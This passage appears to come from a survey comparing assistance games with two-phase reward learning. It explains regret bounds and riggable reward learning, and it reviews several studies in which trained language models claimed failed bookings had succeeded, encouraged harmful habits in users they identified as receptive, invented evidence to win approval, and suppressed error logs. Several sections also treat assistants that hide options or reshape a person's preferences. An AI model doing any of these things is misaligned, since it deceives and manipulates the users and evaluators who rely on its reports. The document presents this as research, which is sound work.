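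The worst-case regret is the larger of n and T/√n. A longer trial raises the first and lowers the second, so the best length is n = T^(2/3), where the two are equal. The worst-case regret is then of order T^(2/3), and no other preset length improves on that order.

Another program keeps trying both formats until their averages differ by clearly more than chance would explain. That takes about 1/Δ² tries, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and each try of the worse format loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. The loss also can't exceed ΔT, the loss from using the worse format for everybody. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when Δ = 1/√T, where both equal √T. For a million readers, the worst-case loss is on the order of 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the preset trial.

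The argument has several assumptions:

- The designer doesn't know Δ. Somebody who knew it roughly could set the right trial length in advance.
- Every unsatisfied reader during the trial counts as a loss. If paid testers read the trial recipes instead, the designer can afford a longer trial, and the main loss is the testers' wages.
- Readers' tastes stay the same. If they change after the program has committed, it can lose readers in proportion to T.
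- One reader's recipe doesn't affect what the program can do for the next.

With only two formats, the more flexible program also stops learning eventually. Its advantage is that the evidence determines when it stops.

A program that updates after every reader can still settle permanently on the worse format if it always uses the one with the better average so far. Suppose paragraphs satisfy 60 percent of readers and steps satisfy 70 percent. If the first reader of paragraphs is satisfied and the first reader of steps isn't, the average for steps is 0 and the average for paragraphs will always be above 0, so the program never tries steps again. This happens with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and over a million readers the program then satisfies about 100,000 fewer than it would by always using steps. The √T result depends on deliberate exploration as well as continued learning.

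### Assistance regret

In the recipe example, a person only reacts to what the program does. In an assistance game she also acts, and how well she and the program do depends on how clearly her actions show what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore measure their joint result.

Their game has T rounds. In round t, the human acts on her current preference θ_t, the assistant responds to her action, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward too, which the assistance problem as defined earlier doesn't allow. As a formula, their α-approximate assistance regret is

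α × max Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r_t

The maximum is over pairs of fixed policies, and r_t is the reward the players actually received in round t.

Suppose Alice wants an apple, blueberry or cherry pie each evening and can communicate only by handing the robot a red or a white bowl. The right pie is worth 1. Over 300 evenings, she wants each filling 100 times. Under the best pair of policies, red might mean apple and white cherry, so the robot gets only the blueberry evenings wrong and earns 200. If Alice picks a bowl at random, no robot policy earns more than 100 on average. A robot that earns 100 then has zero regret by the ordinary measure, which takes her behavior as given, but its assistance regret with α = 1 is 100. The difference comes from the lack of a shared convention, because assistance regret also counts what Alice could have done differently.

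Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that both players can learn such conventions with separate algorithms. Alice's algorithm uses her past preferences to choose a good pair of policies, one for each player, and she plays hers. The robot learns from the rewards which response suits each bowl. Alice's algorithm changes the pair only rarely, so the robot has time to catch up after each change. The total regret is at most the sum of the shortfall of the pairs Alice chose, the robot's losses while catching up, and a small allowance for the chance that she changes too often.

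For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, this regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players agree in advance on a code in which sequences of bowls stand for robot policies, Alice can announce each change, and the rate improves to √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

The fraction α weakens the guarantee. In the bowl example, the best pair earns 200 for every 300 evenings, and 0.63 of that is about 126, so the players could settle at 126 and still meet the guarantee. A robot that always baked apple would earn 100. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The difficulty is in choosing the conventions. If each dish satisfies some preferences and Alice has k signals, the players have to find the k dishes that together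 satisfy the most preferences, and even guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the best total is known to be hard.

The bounds also grow with the number of actions. With ten actions for each player, the T^(3/4) bound is about 100 × T^(3/4), even with a constant of 1 and no logarithm. Since no player can lose more than T, the bound is uninformative until T passes 100 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that this dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

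The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the person. She has to follow the algorithm, or at least behave as steadily as it would, which real users have not agreed to do. Her preferences can vary from round to round, but they have to be fixed before play begins. If they can respond to what the players have done, the guarantee fails. With three fillings and two bowls, an opponent who chose Alice's preferences each evening after studying both players' habits could limit them to getting half the pies right. Some fixed pair would have got at least two thirds right, so the regret against that full benchmark is at least T/6. Such an opponent is much harsher than ordinary changes of taste. Feedback of this kind also raises the question of whether a system might shape the preferences itself.

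Assistance happens within an episode, but this guarantee concerns learning between rounds. The robot gets one signal and makes one response each evening, so it cannot start a crust while it waits or ask again. The pie problem is a long interaction under a single fixed preference, a case that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave as an open extension.

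## Incentives to influence the feedback

A system that receives feedback after it has acted can influence that feedback through its actions. Once a two-phase robot has finished learning, it has no more feedback to influence. How strongly this favors finishing the learning first depends on how the designer scores the robot.

### A leading question

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple pie or a cherry pie. The pie she wants is worth a net 10 to her if it is apple and 7 if it is cherry, because cherries are expensive. The wrong pie is worth 0. The robot can ask "Apple or cherry?", which she answers truthfully, or "You'd like apple, wouldn't you?", to which she always answers "apple" out of politeness.

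| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on her answer | 8.5 | 10 |
| Score based on what she wants | 8.5 | 5 |

The neutral question gives an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 under either score. After the leading question, a robot that takes her answer as its goal always bakes an apple pie and gives itself 10. But half the time she wanted cherry, so the pie is worth only 5 to her on average. A robot that tries to maximize what she actually wants, and knows how she answers, learns nothing from the leading question and would average 3.5 less by asking it instead of the neutral one.

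Both robots learn during the job, but only the one scored on her answers has a reason to ask the leading question. An active reward learner scored the same way would also ask it, even though it asks all its questions before it starts baking.

### When a learning process can be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, made this distinction precise. They studied an agent that learns its reward function and optimizes it at the same time. A learning process, ρ, gives a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. The agent then picks the policy π that maximizes

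Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

where R(h) is the total reward that R assigns to the history. The history affects both this total and the probability of each R, so the agent can raise its score either by doing well or by changing which reward function it learns.

A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent will end up with,

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. Taking Alice's answer as the goal is riggable. The neutral question leads on average to an even mixture of the apple and cherry reward functions, and the leading question always leads to the apple one.

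A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment μ and the agent merely finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

Here η is a fixed rule that assigns reward functions to environments.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the reward function that favors banking, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the one that favors medicine. Whether the child can influence the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the child believes each parent would say.

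| What the parents would say | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Choosing a parent may change the career but can't make "banker" more likely |
| The mother says "banker", the father says "doctor" | Riggable | Choosing a parent chooses the career |

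Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the average of the agent's later beliefs about a fixed fact equals its present belief. The converse is false, since the process in the table's middle row is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and so with the same best behavior. The counterpart can look odd. For the middle row, its reward function is 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of the two if they disagree. If the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker's function.

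An unriggable process can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins instead. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can expect more reward if it swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

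Riggable processes can make an agent give up reward under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother says "banker", the father says "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child asks her anyway, because becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while becoming a doctor gives 1. Both reward functions score asking the father 1 point higher. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions produces this kind of sacrifice.

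Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that works for any learning process. The agent pursues the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy, whatever it does. They tested this in a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money (for a banker) or to a stethoscope (for a doctor), losing 0.1 reward with each step. The default was to ask the mother, so they counted her answer as correct.

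| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Reward it credited itself with | Its true reward | Reward of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

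In the first row, the standard agent already knew what the mother would say but had to hear her answer before it counted. In the second, it avoided a question because it knew the answer would lower its score.

With the same repair, the pie robot would serve whatever Alice would have named if asked the neutral question, so it would gain nothing by asking a leading one. But the designer has to define the default in advance, including what counts as asking, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

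An assistant meets the stronger condition if its model of the person is correct, because θ is a fixed fact about the environment and Bayes' rule changes only the assistant's belief about θ.

### Where feedback enters the two designs

Causal influence diagrams show the same difference as a missing arrow. These are graphs that mark an agent's decisions and its rewards, with arrows from each quantity to whatever it affects. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew them for several designs, including reward modeling, in which an agent learns a reward model from human feedback while it acts. At step i, the person's feedback D_i and the agent's reward R_i are

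D_i = G(S_1, A_1, …, S_i, A_i; θ)

R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1))

G is the process that produces feedback from the states S and actions A so far, and M is the reward model trained on past feedback. The arrows therefore run from the agent's action to the feedback and from the feedback to later rewards. The person's preferences, θ, affect the reward only through the feedback.

In the diagram of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an arrow runs from θ to each reward. The person's actions inform the agent and change the next state, but no arrow runs from them to the reward. The agent can still gain by influencing what the person does. If the agent's hint prompts Alice to turn on the oven, the hint is useful only because a hot oven helps to make the pie she wants.

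Another diagram in the paper shows an agent that has no incentive to influence changes to its reward function, because it judges every plan by its current one. An agent that uses alternating reward learning plans as if its belief were permanent, so it has no incentive to make Alice say "apple" either. An assistance agent takes her future answers into account when it plans, but it has no incentive to distort them as long as θ is fixed and its model of her answers is right.

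*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies more generally when an agent gains by interfering with the process that produces its reward, and gives design principles that prevent it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term *feedback tampering* for influencing the users who train a reward model, and reports that the solutions proposed so far work by removing causal links.

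### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

People can give misleading feedback when they don't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models evaluators who see only some of a system's work, such as a log file, and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. Standard training on their comparisons finds the policy whose work looks best to them.

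Lang and colleagues proved a result for evaluators whose observations depend only on what happened and not on chance. If the learned policy is not truly optimal, and no truly optimal policy looks best to the evaluators, then the learned policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, people overestimate its work more than they would an optimal policy's, and it looks better to them. In overjustification, they underestimate its work less than they would an optimal policy's, but it achieves less real reward.

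In one of their examples, a system can install a package, skip it, or install it with error messages suppressed. The payoffs, chosen for illustration, are 6 for a successful install, 0 for skipping, −5 for a failure with an error message, and −6 for a hidden failure, which is harder to fix. If installs work half the time, installing openly is worth 0.5 on average and suppressing errors is worth 0. But the log is empty after both a skipped install and a hidden failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values an empty log at −3, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and training favors it.

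If the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6, installing openly looks better to her than suppressing errors, but her suspicion creates another incentive. Suppose that installs work only one time in ten. Skipping is then worth 0 and installing openly −3.9, so the system should skip. But skipping leaves an empty log, which an evaluator who assigns 0.9 to a hidden failure values at −5.4, so the system learns to attempt the install instead.

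Lang and colleagues then gave the learning system a correct model of what a simulated evaluator believes. In four tests where standard training had failed, it found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still suppressed errors. A successful install produces the same log with or without suppression, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that overvalues suppression can therefore fit the data perfectly.

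### What systems learn from people's reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the iterated training loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. The feedback was thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from users simulated by other language models. The 128,000 starting prompts covered therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions. In the booking task, the user couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error, and tended to react badly when told. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to continue as if there had been no error.

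In the therapy task, some simulated users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged a harmful habit. When only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from the background information in the conversation. It encouraged their habit and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

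Adding conventional safety data did little to stop this, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the training set. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad advice. It shows the effect of training on such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about its paid raters, so it can't target one rater's weaknesses as it can a user's.

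*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points for the answers, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness barely improved.

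Among answers that were wrong both before and after training, the share that readers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the other. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. In training on programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how students checked code in a pilot study. The model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' own tests.

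These rewards were fixed before the models trained on them, so the models couldn't influence what the reward model learned. The models still became better at getting people to approve wrong answers, because the rewards reflected the judges' weaknesses. Finishing reward learning before training the model therefore doesn't protect people from a system that exploits their mistakes.

Optimization can also turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one, just as it magnified a slight lead for recipes written in paragraphs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies documented sycophancy but did not establish whether the learned reward, the optimization method or both increased it. The paper develops a formal account of the amplification.

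### What an optimal assistant may still hide

*AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function, not on human feedback. The leading question fits this argument. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) tests a stronger claim, that an optimal assistant never keeps information from the person. It calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effects and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information about the world.

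The first result favors assistance. Suppose an assistant's install succeeds half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the install succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log of the install, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore turns the log on, which reveals its own errors. More generally, an assistant never needs to interfere with the person's observations if she can work out from them everything it observes.

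But Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which interference can be the best action:

- The assistant knows something it can't say. A person picks one of ten software versions from a list, and only the assistant knows which are compatible. It deletes the incompatible ones. If she knows that this is its policy, the shorter list is more informative than the full one. The need to interfere disappears if the assistant can tell her directly, at no cost and in terms she understands.
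- The assistant wants to learn what she prefers. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. If both machines on offer are ordinary, her choice reveals only the minor preference. By making one look like a graphics machine, the assistant learns the major one, which it can use when it schedules later jobs. This is unnecessary if she can state her preferences to the assistant.
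- She makes mistakes. One of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7, and she is noisily rational with β = 1. If she reads the full manual, she gets 3.86 on average. If she reads only a summary that names the better option, she compares an expected 4 with 0, makes fewer costly errors, and gets 3.93.

The paper avoids the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs about the world. Real users rarely know the policy, so the person who sees a false label on a computer would be deceived in the ordinary sense, even though the assistant is acting for her benefit.

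In a simulation, a person chose one of five products, and an assistant could hide products from her. Each product had one quality that she could see and one that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the average reward. When it knew two of the hidden qualities and she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which made the choice for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding that many products discarded too much of what she knew. An assistant that underestimates how reliably its user chooses therefore has a reason to take decisions away from her.

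### A wrong model of how she answers

What an answer reveals about a person's preferences depends on what she would have said if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that belief updates in an assistance game therefore depend on the person's whole policy, not only on the action the robot observes. With the leading question, Alice says "apple" whether she wants apple or cherry, so a robot with the right model of her policy keeps its belief that she wants apple at 0.5. A robot that assumes she always answers truthfully raises that belief to 1.

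This mistaken robot expects 8.5 from either question, so it has no incentive either to manipulate Alice or to avoid manipulating her. If the leading question saves Alice time worth 0.1, the robot asks it, expecting 8.6 but earning only 5.1.

Training by trial and error on real people can turn this indifference into an incentive. In the diagram for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent never sees its rewards, since they depend on a θ that only the person knows. Suppose developers supply the missing rewards by scoring each evening with the robot's own final belief. The leading question then scores 10 and the neutral one 8.5, so training favors leading her. The design is formally an assistance game, but its learning process is riggable when the robot has the wrong model.

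Developers can avoid this by training with simulated people, whose θ the program knows. The result depends on how much the simulated people behave like real ones, and *AssistanceZero* acknowledges that the human models in earlier work can differ significantly from real behavior.

### When the robot can change what she wants

All of these guarantees treat θ as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to people whose reward functions change and whom the AI can influence. This adds an arrow from the agent's actions to θ in the diagram, so even a score based on what the person truly wants can reward the agent for influencing what the person wants.

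Suppose Alice prefers cherry pie, which is worth 7 each evening, but three evenings of unwanted apple pie would permanently change her taste to apple, which would then be worth 10. Over thirty evenings, serving only cherry pie earns 210. If the robot scores each pie by what Alice wants that evening, serving only apple pie earns 270, because the first three pies are worth 0 and the other 27 are worth 10 each. If it scores every pie by her original taste, serving only apple pie earns 0.

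The paper compares eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be impractically risk-averse. If the robot is scored by Alice's original taste, it has no reason to change her taste, but it would also keep baking cherry pies if she came to prefer apple on her own.

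## Experiments that compare the two designs

The pie example was built to favor assistance, and so were the small simulated kitchens that Shah and his co-authors used. Experiments with people and with harder tasks can test whether the advantage also appears in tasks that weren't designed to show it. But few of their baselines learn a goal first and then act on it without learning any more, which limits what these experiments can show about the two designs.

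### Helping before the goal is clear

Some people who can't use their own arms steer a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick controls only two kinds of movement at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes to move the arm sideways, lower it or turn its hand. The robot could help if it knew what the user was reaching for. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of helping.

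In the first, "predict, then act", the robot predicts the most likely goal and carries out the command αa + (1 − α)u, where u is the user's command, a is the command that would bring the arm to that goal, and α rises with the robot's confidence. The confidence was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target, and zero beyond D. If α equaled the confidence and D were 20 cm, the robot would give no help 25 cm from the target and would supply three quarters of the command at 5 cm.

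The second, integrated method keeps a belief over all possible goals and updates it with every joystick movement. It picks the motion with the lowest expected remaining cost under that belief. If three bites of food all lie ahead of the fork, it moves the fork forward immediately.

Javdani and colleagues tested both methods on a plate with three bites of food. Twenty-two people without disabilities made five attempts with each method, five with unaided steering, and five with an automatic robot that chose the bite itself. Whichever bite a user wanted, the fork first had to point downward, and turning it took tedious mode switching. The integrated method turned the fork straight away. The predict-then-act robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, because it wasn't confident of the goal until the user had turned the fork. With the integrated method, people finished the whole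 task in 18.5 seconds on average.

They also speared the right bite more often with the integrated method, moved the joystick less, and ranked it above predict-then-act. Eight of the 22 never switched modes. Predict-then-act was not significantly better than unaided steering in success, time or mode switches. The integrated method did worse than predict-then-act on one measure, how much users felt in control. It was also slower than the automatic robot, but some users disliked that robot because it ignored which bite they wanted.

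An easier task gave a more mixed result. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block or a cup. The integrated method was again faster (p = 0.006) and needed less input (p = 0.021). But users again felt more in control with predict-then-act, and they tended to prefer it (an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 for predict-then-act to 7 for the integrated method). With ten people, the preference was not statistically significant. One participant said of the integrated method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

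The two tasks differ in much the same way as the kitchens with shared and separate crusts. In the feeding task, the hard work came first and was the same for every goal. In the grasping task, the hand needed little turning, and the robot could do that near the object. By then, even the predict-then-act robot was confident about the goal.

In both tasks, the predict-then-act robot was late to help, but it kept updating its prediction as the user kept steering. Javdani and colleagues' third experiment has a baseline closer to two-phase learning. A person tied ribbons around four boxes in a row while a robot stamped them, and the two couldn't easily work on the same box at once. The predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50 percent confident which box the person would choose, picked a different one, and stamped it without watching her any further. The integrated robot kept watching and changed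 course if she did. A third robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The results cover 26 people.

| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time (seconds) | 46.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Time for the whole task (seconds) | 58.6 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Trials in which the robot came within 8 cm of the person's hand | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The integrated robot never got in people's way, but it took the longest. People stood idle for 0.46 seconds with it, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed-order robot. They also stood idle for less time with it than with the predict-then-act robot, but that difference was not significant. People gave lower ratings after a near-collision, but otherwise their ratings did not differ significantly between the robots. The comparison of times is not quite fair to the integrated robot, because the other two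 used a more optimized program to plan their arm movements.

### Planning as if the answer were about to arrive

The integrated robot learned while it worked, but it was not an optimal assistant. Its decision problem was too large to solve exactly, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called *hindsight optimization*. In terms of rewards, it gives each action the score

Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

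where Q_θ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a now and then acting with full knowledge of θ. An alternating robot plans as if it will never learn anything more. A robot that uses this score plans as if it will know everything one step from now.

Suppose the crust is ready and Alice is home. This robot assigns a value of 3.3 to filling the pie now, 9 to asking Alice which filling she wants, and 10 to doing nothing, because it expects to learn her preference without asking. It correctly holds back the filling but never asks, so it has to guess at the last minute unless Alice names her filling unprompted. If she does, it gets the full reward of 10.

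Shared control is the favorable case because the user has to steer, which provides evidence about their goal whatever the robot does. A robot that deliberately gathered information would move the arm to places where users with different goals would steer in different directions. Javdani and colleagues preferred to avoid this, citing earlier findings that people get frustrated when a system treats them as a source of answers.

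Fern and colleagues had used the same approximation in their early trials with 12 people. In one game, the player crossed a grid of cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each cell. The assistant, which didn't know her goal, could open a door for her before each move. Fern and colleagues divided the number of actions the player took by the smallest number she would have needed alone. The average ratio was 0.49. It was 0.45 with a cruder rule, which assumes that the assistant will help only once and the player will finish alone. An assistant that knew the goal would have reached 0.22, and no assistant could reach zero because the player always opened the first door.

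In the second game, the player cooked one of seven dishes with ingredients from two shelves. The ratios were higher, at 0.60 and 0.59. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, so the assistant had less evidence about which dish the player was cooking. Because the player had to put a wrong ingredient back on the shelf, the assistant often did nothing instead of fetching the most likely ingredient.

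The baseline in these games is the calculated performance of a perfect player without help. Real players make detours, so the ratios probably understate how much effort the assistants saved them. But Fern and colleagues did not test a robot that learned the goal first and then took over, so their results are evidence about whether an assistant can help while uncertain and don't show whether it does better than a two-phase one.

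### A baseline that finishes learning first

De Peuter and Kaski did test such a robot, in the simulations of day trips and stock management mentioned earlier. One two-phase system learned by asking the simulated person to compare options, and another learned by watching her work for a set number of steps.

For the day trip, the person chose among 100 places to visit in up to 12 hours. The researchers counted each question she answered or action she took as one interaction. Over 75 simulated trips, the advising assistant produced significantly better plans than every baseline from 18 interactions onward, and the hybrid, which could also change the plan directly, did so from 8 onward.

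The stock-management task lasted 50 steps, and De Peuter and Kaski ran it 20 times.

| System | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant that works directly and can hand a step back to the person | 163.1 |
| Two-phase: watch for 10 steps, then take over | 165.6 |
| Advice plus direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Automatic system that knows the true reward | 187.6 |

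The second row matters most for the choice between the designs. De Peuter and Kaski included that system to represent assistance as Shah and his co-authors and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it. It could hand control to the person whenever it was unsure, and it learned from what she did. It scored slightly less than the two-phase system, but the standard errors are about 9 points, so the results don't distinguish the two. Since an optimal assistant can't do worse on average, either the planner missed some available reward or the difference is chance. The two-phase system also had a small advantage, since the table gives its result for the best of several switching times.

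The advising assistant learned the person's reward function slightly better than the baselines, but the difference was too small to explain its lead, which De Peuter and Kaski attribute more to her ignoring bad advice. Advising also takes more of her time, because with advice alone she has to act at all 50 steps, compared with ten in the two-phase system. When the researchers allowed very few interactions, the best system never consulted her and worked from its prior.

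### When the person is still finding out what she likes

All these experiments assume that the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. The paper's version has four options and 50 rounds, and each option gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. In each round a simulated person requests an option, and the robot chooses which one she gets. Only she sees the reward.

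Suppose Alice is trying four new teas, and she asks for the same tea again if she liked the last cup and for a different one if she didn't. This strategy works poorly for Alice alone, because she keeps abandoning the best tea after one disappointing cup. But the robot can tell from her next request whether she liked the last cup, whichever tea it served. It can therefore keep a full record of the payoffs and choose as well as if it had observed them directly. Chan and colleagues proved this, and in their simulations the help of a trained robot cut her average shortfall over 50 rounds from about 7 to 3.5. The best strategy without help had a shortfall of 3.2.

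A robot that thinks Alice already knows her favorite tea wrongly takes the same requests as evidence of which tea she likes best. Chan and colleagues trained one robot with the correct model of each strategy and another that assumed the person knew the payoffs and usually requested the best option. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Robot with the right model | Robot that assumes she already knows |
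|---|---|---|
| Usually the option with the best average so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options that might be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot with the wrong model was worse than no help in four of the five cases. Even the robot with the right model slightly harmed the person who already chose almost perfectly, because its training was imperfect. It could have avoided this by copying her requests.

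Both robots in this experiment are assistants, trained in the same way to learn and act in one policy, so the table shows the effect of the model of the person and can't rank the two designs. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot moves first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. The trained robot first worked through all the options so that the person could learn what she liked, then watched her choose, then took over and picked her apparent favorite. It wasn't programmed to work in phases, but a learning phase was the best plan in a game where the robot sees the person's choices only by giving up its own turn. A two-phase designer who had picked the right phase lengths could have written nearly the same program by hand.

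### Assistants that learned to assist by practice

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, too, two artificial agents that trained together began to share information, seek it, and ask and answer questions. The trained assistant then worked with a human user, who gave it no demonstrations and no reward function, and the pair did significantly better than a person working alone. The experiment shows that such learning can transfer to people, but it again uses a person working alone as the baseline and doesn't include a two-phase system.

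The largest test is in *AssistanceZero*, where an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10^400, too many for a table of how likely each goal is. The reward is 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one, whether the person or the assistant does it.

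The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. Simulated people building alone completed 70.8 percent of the house with 200 actions. An assistant trained with basic PPO contributed nothing. The most carefully tuned version, which was rewarded only for its own actions and had an extra incentive to place correct blocks, built 7.2 percent of the house. The researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks.

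Their own method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs, or *heads*, which propose actions, estimate how well the game will go, predict the block at each position in the finished house, and predict what the person will do next. The resulting assistant built 27 percent of the house, helping the simulated person reach 79.8 percent completion with 158 actions.

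Goal prediction and action selection are therefore separate parts of this system, but the system does not use two-phase learning, in which the learning module stops before the work begins. At each imagined step, the search tries an action, samples a response from the person's predicted behavior, and uses that response to predict the goal again. A plan can thus depend on what the person will reveal several moves later.

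After training, the assistant did as well without the search (80.2 percent of the house and 158 actions), so the network had learned the results of the planning. In a smaller test, an assistant trained without a memory of earlier steps built none of the house on balance, compared with 25.2 percent for the full version, and the simulated person needed 192 actions instead of 154. The assistant without memory could still see every block and who had last touched it, so this test comes close to isolating the effect of learning during the task, although removing the memory may also have made the network harder to train.

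The researchers then compared their assistant with two others, trained in ways that resemble common methods for training AI systems. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games, as a code-completion program learns from code. The fine-tuned assistant had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. All three worked with a more realistic simulated person.

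| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| Trained by assistance | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Both baselines learn by imitation, and neither optimizes a reward learned from people, so the table does not compare assistance with two-phase reward learning. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been hard to apply because people would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is difficult to judge whether moving left was better than moving up. They add that in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as the full method. That is weaker support for the omission here, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to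 imitate, while the assistance-trained one practiced at length with rewards from a program that knew the true plan.

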